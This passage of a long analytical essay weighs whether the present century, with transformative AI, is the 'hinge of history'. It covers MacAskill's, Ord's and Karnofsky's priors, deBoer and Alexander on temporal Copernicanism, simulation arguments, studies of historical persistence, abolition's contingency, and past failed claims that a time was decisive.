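MacAskill avoids this conclusion by also accepting the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* shows why the two effects cancel. A history with *N* people is weighted by *N*, because it gives you more chances to exist, but your chance of occupying one particular place in it is 1/*N*. The product is 1, so learning your place leaves you with your original beliefs about the length of history. MacAskill notes that his argument survives this, because he takes the population size as given and estimates only how likely you are to be among the most influential people. But once you know your place in history, that likelihood depends on whether early people tend to be more influential than late ones.

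MacAskill thinks they probably do. He counts the small population, the single planet and rapid growth as evidence rather than as part of the prior, though he told commenters that the choice of label mattered little. He ends his 2020 paper by saying that the most influential people "may well live within the next few thousand years". If "may well" means a 50% chance and "few" means five, the average century in that period has a 1% chance of containing them. Believers who put this century's chance at 10% or 30% are higher by a factor of ten or thirty, and ordinary evidence could close that gap.

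### Ord's prior and the objections to it

In the comments on the forum post, Toby Ord proposed that the prior probability that a time is decisive should be higher for earlier times instead of equal for all times. He reasoned that some decisive events, such as extinction or lock-in, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one.

Suppose the event has the same unknown chance of happening in each century, and *n* centuries have passed without it. If we initially treat every value of that chance as equally likely, the probability that the event happens in the next century is 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Ord prefers a Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two rules give one in 2,002 and one in 4,002. Ord would rather measure history in people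 than in years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century amounts to about a twentieth of history so far, and the probabilities rise to about 5% and 2.5%.

MacAskill complained that this felt like someone pulling a rabbit out of a hat. If the first human had applied Laplace's rule to the question of who would be the strongest person ever, they would have given themselves a 50% chance, even if they expected billions of successors. The probabilities also fail to add up. If there will be exactly three people, the chances that each is the most influential come to

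½ + ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = ¾

although one of the three must be. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for arbitrary superlatives, only where the length of history is very uncertain or where one event prevents later ones. For an event such as lock-in, the missing quarter is just the chance that it has not happened by the third person's time. The two men were, as MacAskill noticed, talking about different propositions. Ord's prior is about whether a decisive event will happen, and MacAskill's is about whether we are the people who can do most about the future.

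Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that the result depends on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule gives a probability of roughly 20% if history begins with the industrial revolution, but about one in two million if it begins with the first mammals. Counting people instead of time reduces the problem, because early populations were so small, but doesn't remove it. The second is that the rule can be applied to too many possible events. If it gives the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of every other set of values, the total probability soon becomes absurd. Ord suggested adjusting the rule for each type of event, but this brings back the judgments that a neutral prior was supposed to replace.

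The most damaging objection is that Ord's approach implies that the event should have happened already. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it was only one in 2,001, which Ord admitted "reflects poorly on the prior". This also weakens his suggestion that people who are unsure which prior to use should mix them. Suppose you treat each twentieth of past humanity as one period, and give a 10% weight to Laplace's rule and a 90% weight to a prior on which the event practically never happens. If those weights stay fixed, the chance for the next period is about 0.45%. But the uneventful past was 21 times as likely under the second prior, so the weight on Laplace's rule should fall to about 0.5% and the chance to about one in 4,000.

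Even so, one in 4,000 is 25,000 times as high as one in 100 million. Being slightly unsure of MacAskill's prior is enough to remove most of the extraordinary burden of proof. MacAskill later called Ord's proposal a "red herring", arguing that any advantage of living early should come from specific arguments and not from the prior.

### Karnofsky's steps towards 15%

Karnofsky accepts that he has a burden of proof and tries to work out how large it is. He gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives a third for the first two steps and a sixth for all three, which he rounds to 15–30%, depending on how strictly one defines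 the most important century.

He then makes the sceptic's case as strongly as he can. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. But Karnofsky himself describes a civilisation lasting billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which would put the prior below one in ten million.

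Karnofsky raises the prior again by arguing that the most important century would probably be the one in which a galactic civilisation gets started, and that this would happen early if it happened at all. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes. It seems reasonable to expect the launch within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100. Either way, a given century has about a one-in-1,000 chance, which Karnofsky says is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate. Reaching 15–30% from there takes a Bayes factor of between 180 and 430, which requires strong evidence but far less than a factor of ten million would.

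He closes part of the gap with a report by Open Philanthropy that forecasts AI using almost no information about it. The report extends the reasoning behind Laplace's rule. If people had been trying to build AI as capable as themselves for thousands of years, their failure so far would suggest that success was not near. But the field dates from 1956, and the coming decades will account for a large share of all the effort put into it. The report's best guess, as of 2021, was a 20% chance of such AI by 2100, with a range of 5–35%. Applying Karnofsky's two 50% steps to that guess gives a 5% chance of a decisive century, about a third of his lower figure.

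The rest of the estimate therefore depends mostly on those two steps, which have no base rate to support them. There have been many inventions, but none has yet fixed the future of civilisation. Someone who put each step at 5% instead of 50% would get a final probability of one in 2,000.

Karnofsky also objects to the habit of dismissing any claim that sounds wild or self-important. He says that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that we should be suspicious of a way of thinking that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. A sceptic can answer that a rule which is wrong about only one century in ten million is very accurate. But accuracy is the wrong standard if that one century matters more than all the others together.

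### Years, people or inventions

The popular version of the argument comes from deBoer. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer proposes a "temporal Copernican principle", on which we should assume that we don't live at a privileged time either. He calculates that if humanity lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers 0.33% of human existence, and he asks why we should think that small part is special. The correct figure is 0.033%, which strengthens his point. He accepts that we could live at a special time, but would want extraordinary evidence for it.

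The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticised, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He pointed out that the closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably a nuclear false alarm in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime. Alexander chose that example with hindsight, but it illustrates that people were far more likely to invent a new way to end the world in the 20th century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC.

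He explains that different kinds of events are spread over different things. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over years, so deBoer's method works for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions are spread over technical and economic progress, much of which is recent. The table gives Alexander's estimates of the share of history within deBoer's life, except that the first line uses deBoer's full 100 years.

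| What the events are spread over | Share within one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% |
| People | 7% |
| Productivity growth, in proportional terms | 15% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | 20% |
| Productivity growth, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Growth in world output, in absolute terms | 66% |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, so the answer depends almost entirely on the measure chosen. Alexander prefers proportional growth, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. He gives a 15% prior that the most exciting technological advance so far happened in deBoer's lifetime. Because history contains two very large changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another in a lifetime. He more hesitantly suggests a 7% chance of an apocalypse.

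The 15% and 20% figures are probably too high if they are meant to cover all of economic history. World output tripled during deBoer's life, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion. For that to be a fifth of all proportional growth, output must have tripled five times, from a starting point of about $500 billion. Economists' rough estimate for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion. With that starting point, deBoer's lifetime contains about 10% of the growth, and the chance of another revolution during it falls from 30% to 20%. That is still substantial, but it is based on only two past cases, and it is the chance of a change as large as the industrial revolution, which did not settle the future for good. Applying Karnofsky's two 50% steps reduces it to 5%.

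The 7% has a different weakness, which Alexander acknowledges. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been alive to see it. This measures how surprised we should be if the end comes, not how likely the end is. Estimating that likelihood requires a prior for the total number of people who will ever live. Gott's prior gives a similar answer. If 114 billion people have been born and ten billion more will be born in the next century, the chance that the last person ever born is among those ten billion is about 8%. But someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, as MacAskill does, would reject that calculation.

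Alexander himself puts little weight on any of these figures once better evidence is available. He says the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers similarly objected that the usual odds of an aeroplane crash don't apply once a wing has come off. Both comparisons assume that the evidence is easy to interpret, but people disagree about whether AI progress is a sign of a decisive moment or of another useful technology.

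### Evidence of a simulation

MacAskill's forum post includes a stranger argument about simulations. If our descendants can run detailed simulations of the past, they will probably simulate its most important periods most often, as historians today write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. Someone who seems to live at the hinge of history should then suspect that they are in a simulation. This would weaken the case for reducing existential risk, because a simulated world may end soon and saving it would not protect a vast future.

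The 2017 paper *That is not dead which can eternal lie* considers the possibility that advanced civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool because computation will then take less energy. It suggests that, under both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumptions, we may be more likely to be a simulation of history run in that distant era than to be the only population that really lives this early.

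How much this should worry anyone depends on what else could make the present seem decisive. A commenter on MacAskill's post assigned prior probabilities of 0.1% to living at the hinge, 10% to living in a simulation, and 1% to there being a convincing but mistaken argument that we live at the hinge. If each of these would make the present seem decisive, the posterior probabilities are about 0.9%, 90% and 9%. But 1% is a very low prior for people being persuaded by a bad argument. If that prior is 50% instead, the probability of a simulation falls to 17% and that of a mistake rises to 83%. MacAskill likewise prefers the "more banal" explanation that some of the arguments are not very strong.

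Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that simulations would not reduce the influence of the people who really live at the hinge. In his example, those people can affect 10⁶⁰ future lives, and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times. People in a less important period can affect 10⁵⁵ lives and are simulated 10⁴² times. If each person estimates how much good they can expect to do, allowing for the chance that they are simulated, someone who seems to be at the hinge gets about 10¹⁰ lives and someone who seems to be in the other period gets about 10¹³, so the other period looks a thousand times more important. But if one asks which rule would do the most good if everyone in the same apparent position followed it, the simulated copies make no difference, and the hinge is 100,000 times more important.

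The second question is better for choosing a policy that real and simulated people would adopt for the same reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether an individual should reason that way. Either way, the argument can't show that no time is decisive, because the simulations would exist only if some real people got through the period their descendants want to study.

### Whether the case is still informal

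In 2020, MacAskill complained that the evidence for living at a decisive time consisted of "merely informal arguments". He said they were not based on data, nor generally on extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and that few outsiders had criticised them in depth. He saw little reason to give them more weight than a single well-run trial.

Most of that complaint is now out of date when it comes to AI's abilities. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, relies on measured trends in computing power and efficiency. Economists have modeled what happens when AI does research, and researchers have tested how much of it AI can already do. Outside critics such as Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have examined the case in detail. The complaint still applies to lock-in, for which there are thought experiments and analogies but nothing to measure.

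This limits how far the new evidence can raise the overall probability. Suppose you began with Open Philanthropy's 20% chance of sufficiently capable AI this century and Karnofsky's two 50% steps, for a total of 5%. If progress since then had made you certain that such AI was coming, the total would rise only to 25%. If you had instead put the chance that AI leads to lock-in at one in 1,000, the same certainty would raise the total from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000. A benchmark result can't make up for a low estimate of the later steps unless it is also evidence about them.

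MacAskill has nevertheless changed his mind considerably. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted the "outside view", on which broad trends should continue because any given time is unlikely to be special, with an "inside view" based on how things work in detail. He said he had been informally comparing their predictions since 2017, and the inside view had been more accurate about the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had put people in a "radically different position epistemically", since models were now doing well on tests of their ability to do AI research.

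He gave one new argument for singling out the present decade. Companies are increasing their investment in AI so fast that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring an unusually large share of the progress towards human-level AI. This argument is more specific than the long record of growth, which could not distinguish our century from the next few. But it concerns when AI will improve, and a decade of rapid improvement need not settle anything permanently.

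His comparison of the two views is weak evidence for the larger claim. He wished he had kept score more formally, and the cases he mentioned all played out within a few years, so they can't show that inside views are reliable about influence over millions of years. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his current views. A year later, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was still not entirely convinced. He reviewed the evidence that AI progress had accelerated in 2026 and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appeared.

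MacAskill had come to trust detailed arguments about AI more than a general presumption that the present is ordinary. In the interview, he did not identify an error in the base-rate argument or give a new probability for the hinge of history hypothesis. Someone who trusts the detailed arguments less can look at the same progress and keep a much lower estimate, and they will keep disagreeing with him until there is better evidence about whether anything decided now would last.

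## Historical evidence: how far earlier generations shaped what followed

Past generations also made choices they hoped would last, and we can see how some of them turned out. If earlier people had great and lasting influence and knew it, it would be easier to believe that people alive now are in the same position. MacAskill instead argues from history that people's influence over the distant future has grown as they have learned more, so later generations will probably have more of it than we do.

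### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to do good and can either spend some money then or pass it on to us. He thinks we should clearly prefer to receive it. Nobody in 1600 knew that asteroids or supervolcanoes could wipe out humanity, and nobody could have stopped them. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. They also regarded slavery as natural and just, and approved of torture and violence against heretics. MacAskill considers these moral views the most important difference, because someone who held them would have had a very different idea of doing good.

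The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer. By 1970, Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had identified possible risks from intelligent machines. But scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and philosophers began to study population ethics (how to value the creation of new people) seriously only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, succeeded even later, so earlier researchers could not have known what kind of AI they needed to make safe. MacAskill expects knowledge to keep growing, which should allow people in coming decades and centuries to do more good than we can with the same resources.

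MacAskill also considers people who only want to help their contemporaries. He thinks their opportunities have improved over time, although the world used to be much poorer, which might suggest that doing good was easier then. In the 1920s, nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s, eradicating smallpox was extremely cost-effective, but donors could not reliably have picked it out from the many aid projects that failed.

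These examples are better evidence of a sharp recent rise than of a long trend. Most of the discoveries on MacAskill's list were made within a single lifetime, and, as Mogensen points out, MacAskill says little to show that people in 1600 had more influence than people before them. A sudden rise might continue or level off. MacAskill accepts that learning must eventually slow and may have been slowing for fifty years. He needs this concession because otherwise his argument would imply that every generation should save rather than spend.

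### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen finds it surprising that influence could have grown at all, since people can affect those who come after them but not those who came before. The people of 1600, for example, helped to shape the institutions, beliefs and opportunities of everyone since. MacAskill had considered a narrower version of this point in a footnote, where he calculated that the first person ever to live has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the person halfway through history. Early people therefore don't have vastly more lives to affect, but they may have more power over how those lives go.

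Whether that power counts depends on MacAskill's distinction between direct spending and investment, which is unclear. He treats time spent recruiting altruists as investment, and Mogensen asks whether the same goes for money spent recruiting them, or for making existing altruists more powerful. If founding a religious order is direct spending, people in 1600 may have had excellent opportunities, an exception MacAskill allows for in another footnote. If it is investment, his measure leaves out one of the main ways they could have shaped the future.

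The argument also relies on past people's ignorance, which lowers their influence only if their own beliefs determine what they would have chosen. Mogensen's revised definition allows for this, so the comparison with 1600 still holds. But the argument implies that the present generation is the most influential so far, which still conflicts with MacAskill's base-rate argument.

Mogensen's most practical objection is that knowing spending can achieve more than it used to isn't enough to decide whether to spend or save, because investing may have become more worthwhile at the same rate. Suppose a sum of money would have done 1 unit of good in 1920 and would do 10 today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Influence would have risen tenfold, but nobody would ever have had a reason to prefer saving.

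This could happen only if savers lost most of their money's value, because a sum that survived intact from 1920 would do 10 units of good now. Such losses are quite possible over a century. Wars and inflation have destroyed many fortunes, and trustees can spend a bequest on something the donor would have hated. MacAskill therefore needs evidence both that resources will reach people who share the giver's aims and that those people will know more.

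### How long the effects of the past last

The influence people in 1600 had through their successors depends on how long values and institutions last. Economists have tried to measure this by looking for traces of old events in modern data. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, tested whether Africans trust other people less today if slave traders raided their ancestors heavily. In the 1840s, a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had seized about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Suspicion of everyone was sensible in such conditions, and parents may have passed it on to their children.

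The data came from a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 countries. Interviewers asked how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and others, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Nunn and Wantchekon compared the answers with the number of people slave traders had taken from each group, relative to the size of its territory. Members of groups that had lost more people were less trusting. When losses were one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. For trust in neighbours, that is about 0.15 points on the scale.

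One alternative explanation is that groups that were already mistrustful sold more slaves. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many people traders took but probably had no other effect on trust. The result was similar. In Asia and Europe, where this trade did not take place, they found no significant link between trust and distance from the coast. Among people living outside their group's homeland, the history of their ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they lived. This suggests that mistrust handed down in families was a larger part of the cause than bad local institutions.

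Even if the effect is real, it is modest. Leaving aside differences between countries, all the factors Nunn and Wantchekon measured together explain 5.4% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours, and the slave trade accounts for 16–27% of that. So roughly a century after it ended, a trade that lasted more than 400 years explains about 1% of the variation. The effect may also be fading. Nunn and Wantchekon cite a study of East Germans, who came to favour more government intervention than West Germans during 45 years of division. The study estimated that the difference would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

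Another problem is that neighbouring places resemble one another, so a thousand people in one region provide less independent evidence than a thousand scattered across a continent. The economist Morgan Kelly found in a 2019 discussion paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, that ignoring this can make the significance of a result wrong by several orders of magnitude. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, illustrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns and two maps of random noise, on which nearby towns have similar values. They treat one map as a historical event and the other as a modern outcome. Because the maps are unrelated, a standard test should find a significant link about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of their simulations.

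Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies of persistence, including one that links medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The link between the slave trade and trust survived when they added simple controls for latitude and longitude. With their fuller correction, its p-value rose to 0.58, so chance alone would produce a link at least as strong more than half the time. They had also added controls for three cities in western Nigeria, so spatial correlation may not explain the whole change. They stress that they have not disproved any particular study. In their view, the effects of distant events could be as large as researchers in this field believe or as small as most historians think, and the data are not enough to tell which.

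If the slave trade made people in 2005 suspicious of their neighbours, it had a lasting effect that the traders did not intend. But this would not count as influence in MacAskill's sense, because nobody at the time could have foreseen the effect and used it to do good. A group that set out to change people's values and succeeded would be a better comparison for people who now hope to influence the development of AI.

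### Whether the abolition of slavery depended on one movement

MacAskill's main example of such a group is the British campaign against slavery, which he discusses in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism. He judges the long-term value of a change by its significance, persistence and contingency, the extent to which it would not have happened anyway. Abolition was significant, and slavery is now illegal in every country, so the dispute is mostly about contingency.

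The British campaign against slavery began in the late 1780s with a small group of activists in London. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, describes how petitions flooded Parliament within a few years and how people across the country boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery itself.

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy notes that research in the 1970s showed the slave economy remained lucrative well into the 19th century. MacAskill adds that traders shipped more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. Abolition was also expensive, which suggests that slavery was not already about to end. The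 price of sugar in Britain rose by about half, the government paid slave owners compensation equal to 40% of its annual spending, and suppressing other countries' slave trades cost almost 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

The historian David Eltis makes a more plausible argument for inevitability. He argues that liberal ideas were spreading in north-western Europe, and that people who believed in equal rights would eventually have had to oppose slavery. MacAskill replies that societies can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. The United States, for example, conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and a Mississippi prison that forced convicts to pick cotton under threat of whipping gave up its worst practices only in the 1970s.

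MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, who called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident" in his book *Moral Capital* (2006). In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown explains that many people already thought slavery was wrong but accepted it as the way the world worked. During the American Revolution, British and American politicians began to blame each other for it, which turned private discomfort into a political issue. Without the revolution, he thinks, fear of offending slaveholders in North America and the Caribbean would probably have prevented even gradual reform. The historian Michael Taylor similarly thinks the 1833 abolition law could have come decades later without the recent reform of Parliament and the recent rebellion of enslaved people in Jamaica.

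MacAskill concludes from this that slavery could still have been legal and widespread today if history had gone differently. The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast attribute much the same view to Brown, but he is more cautious in the Asterisk interview. He says slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century and that its worldwide abolition was not inevitable, but adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important campaigner in England, had died of smallpox at six. He also says nobody can know how events would have turned out.

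Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasises the contingency of the activists' choices. The difference matters for judging how much power a small group can have. If the aftermath of the American Revolution created a rare opportunity, other people might have taken it if Clarkson and his colleagues had not campaigned. The period would then have been unusually important, but each campaigner would have made less difference than their success suggests.

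The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. He says MacAskill barely discusses the Haitian revolution and, as far as he recalls, never mentions the American Civil War. This is slightly unfair, because MacAskill does discuss the payments and includes enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery, but the omissions are important. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, since enslaved people there won their freedom by fighting and declared independence in 1804, three years before Britain ended its slave trade. According to an openDemocracy article, historians such as Steven Hahn see the enlistment of slaves in the Union army as part of a much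 larger slave rebellion. If these struggles contributed substantially to abolition, it depended less on a few people in London.

### A delay or a permanent difference

Even if the British campaign was essential, it may only have made abolition happen sooner. Ethiopia did not abolish slavery until 1942, and Saudi Arabia and Yemen not until 1962. If the rest of the world had been equally slow, millions more people would have been enslaved. But a delay of one or two centuries would hardly affect the value of a future lasting millions of years, unless something during the delay had made slavery permanent. MacAskill suggests that abolition might otherwise have come "centuries or even millennia" later. That would make it one of the most important moral changes in history, but even a delay that long would have changed the distant future little.

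The campaigners were also poor at predicting the results of their own work. Brown says they expected slavery to decline steadily once the trade ended, but it did not, and they had to start a second campaign. In 1824 one of its leaders, Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years, but Parliament passed the abolition law nine years later.

Abolitionists did not need good forecasts, however, because they were trying to stop an existing cruelty. They did not need modern moral views either. According to Brown, almost all European opponents of slavery believed in racial inferiority in some form, and none took much interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. This is a problem for the inductive argument, because MacAskill's comparison with 1600 suggests that scientific ignorance and bad moral beliefs leave people with little influence,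 but his own best example of lasting moral change is the work of people with both. Shaping values may be too large an exception to that argument to mention only in a footnote.

### How far this carries over to AI

In *AI and the Historian*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis told Adamantidi (2026) that AI is close to being a revolution and may be comparable to steam power, electricity or aviation. He was not sure that it was more fundamental than the personal computer and the web. If those comparisons are right, the people now developing AI will probably change the world a great deal but have little control over the result. The engineers who built the first steam engines did not choose the politics of industrial society, and probably could not have.

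Believers in AI lock-in would answer that AI could remove the causes of change that undid every earlier attempt to control the future. Historical evidence can't refute this, because no earlier technology could enforce its makers' wishes after they died, but it also contains no example of values becoming permanent. The abolition case is better evidence of how values spread before any lock-in. Brown attributes the British movement's worldwide reach to Britain being the leading power after 1815, when it could put diplomatic and military pressure on other slave-trading nations. He agrees that changes in the United States could have a similarly outsized effect today. The success of people who hope to shape AI may therefore depend as much on which country or company leads its development as on the quality of their ideas.

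The inductive argument applies only if later people will still have the same choices. In MacAskill's earlier example, we have a 60% chance of using some resources correctly and our successors would have an 80% chance, so we should pass the resources on. But if there is a probability *q* that the opportunity disappears before they can act, their chance falls to 0.8 × (1 − *q*), and acting now is better if *q* is above 25%. If the resources doubled in the meantime and did twice as much good, acting now would be better only if *q* were above 62.5%.

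Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century would not be enough to reverse MacAskill's advice in this example. But the chance to influence how people build the first transformative AI will end once they have built it, even if humanity survives and later generations remain free to change their values. For work of that kind, *q* is roughly the chance that such AI arrives before the successors do. MacAskill leaves the risk of extinction or lock-in out of influentialness and accounts for it in a separate part of Trammell's model, the rate at which a giver should discount the future. So on his definition, later people could be more influential than we are even when waiting for them would be a mistake.

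## The reliability of people who say their time is decisive

Acting now instead of waiting makes sense only if somebody can tell that AI is about to close off choices. In 2020 MacAskill doubted that anyone, himself included, could judge such things well, and because of this doubt he called the hinge of history hypothesis "fishy". A claim is fishy in his sense if it is improbable and a fairly ordinary mistake would lead people to believe it anyway. Believing such a claim is therefore evidence of having made the mistake.

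### How a conclusion can count against the reasoning

MacAskill explains the idea with two deals from a pack of cards. In the first, the cards come out jumbled. The probability of that exact order was about one in 10⁶⁸, but nobody would doubt that the dealer had shuffled, because no other plausible explanation makes that order any likelier. In the second, the clubs come out from two to ace, then the diamonds, and so on through the pack. A shuffle is no more likely to produce this order than the jumbled one, but an already sorted pack would produce it every time. If you had thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-million chance the dealer was using a sorted, unshuffled pack, you should now think this about 10⁶² times likelier than a shuffle.

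He thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is like the second deal, because bad reasoning could easily produce it. How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning would do so. Suppose that people living at a decisive time would have a 90% chance of recognising it. A false alarm occurs when people at an ordinary time reach the same conclusion on grounds that seem just as good. The table shows how confident a believer should be, for two prior probabilities and several false alarm rates.

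| Rate of false alarms | Prior of one in 1,000 | Prior of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

The strength of the fishiness objection therefore depends on the prior. It is very strong for someone who starts at one in 1,000 and could easily be fooled. A donor who asks only whether this century matters more than any of the next nine starts at one in ten, and for them the belief is more likely true than false unless false alarms happen more than 10% of the time.

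MacAskill suspects that he and Parfit are biased, because they see the present more clearly than other times and want more action against extinction. He therefore expects many false alarms. He adds that people who have decided the world should take extinction more seriously tend to collect arguments for that conclusion instead of weighing both sides.

General suspicion of people who say their time is decisive matters most when nobody can check their reasoning. Direct evidence counts for more than such suspicion. Researchers can check parts of the case about AI by testing how much AI research AI can do. Nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years, so believers have most reason to worry about fooling themselves on that question.

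### Five earlier claims

In the third century BC, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin, one of several warring Chinese states, to conquer the others, calling the time "the one moment in ten thousand ages" (in the translation MacAskill quotes). He argued that Qin was strong enough to unify the world, but that if its ruler hesitated, the other states would recover and form an alliance that nobody could ever defeat. MacAskill offers this as an example of people overrating what is in front of them, which is odd because Li Si was largely right. Qin had conquered its rivals by 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell about fifteen years later, China repeatedly returned to unified imperial rule until 1912. Li Si exaggerated, and his "world" was only China, but few moments in Chinese history have mattered as much.

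William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, predicted that Christ would return in about 1843. He took the 2,300 days mentioned in the Book of Daniel to be years and counted them from 457 BC. Tens of thousands of Americans came to believe him. When the year passed without incident, his followers settled on 22 October 1844, but Christ did not return then either. Miller's method gave him no way to discover his mistake before the date arrived.

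The scientists who built the atomic bomb had much better grounds for thinking their time was decisive. In June 1945, a committee of them in Chicago, led by James Franck, advised the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that other countries could work out the same physics, that secrecy would protect America for only a few years, and that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. After the war, many of the bomb's makers told the public that the world had to choose between international control and catastrophe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two powers went on to build tens of thousands of them without agreeing to international control. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The scientists were right about the arms race, but it is hard to say whether they were too pessimistic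 about catastrophe or the world was lucky, though the false alarm of 1983 suggests that luck played some part.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The world's population was growing faster than ever, and he did not believe farmers could keep up. Famines did kill several million people that decade, but new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests, and population growth began to slow at about the time the book came out. Such mistakes can be dangerous. In *Chronocentrism and the "End of History" Illusion*, the economist Marc Bellemare (2013) points out that anyone who believes the world has entered an era of permanent famine will probably accept drastic limits on how many children people may have.

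The fifth claim comes from AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose programs had already proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. None of these predictions came true on time. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997.

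Karnofsky disputes the common view that such forecasts began an unbroken tradition of hype, citing Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts. The review found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have commonly exaggerated even that period's hype. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. The reviewer guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the early optimism persuasive at the time, but he could not be confident.

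Karnofsky concludes that this history does not place a massive burden of proof on careful forecasts today. That seems fair, but Simon and Newell's failure in the same field is still relevant. They were leading experts who saw real progress and badly misjudged how much work remained. Their mistake is a better reason to doubt predicted dates than to doubt AI's importance, since a technology that arrives late can still be decisive.

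### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

These examples don't show how often people are wrong when they say their time is decisive, because someone could choose equally accurate examples to favour either side. They could embarrass believers in AI by replacing Li Si and the atomic scientists with two more prophets like Miller, or help them by replacing Miller and Ehrlich with people who recognised the importance of the printing press or the steam engine.

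To find out how reliable such people are, one would have to collect all their claims, including the forgotten ones. Failed prophecies are more likely to be remembered, because they make good stories and successful ones soon look like common sense. And if a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so every past warning of extinction that anyone can examine must have been false or premature, however well founded it was.

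How often people have been right about the importance of their own time also depends on what counts as being right. A commenter on deBoer's essay could not name an uneventful century in recorded history and concluded that "History is all turning points." By that standard, nearly everyone who called their own time important was correct. If the standard is influence over the next million years, it is too early to judge almost any of their claims.

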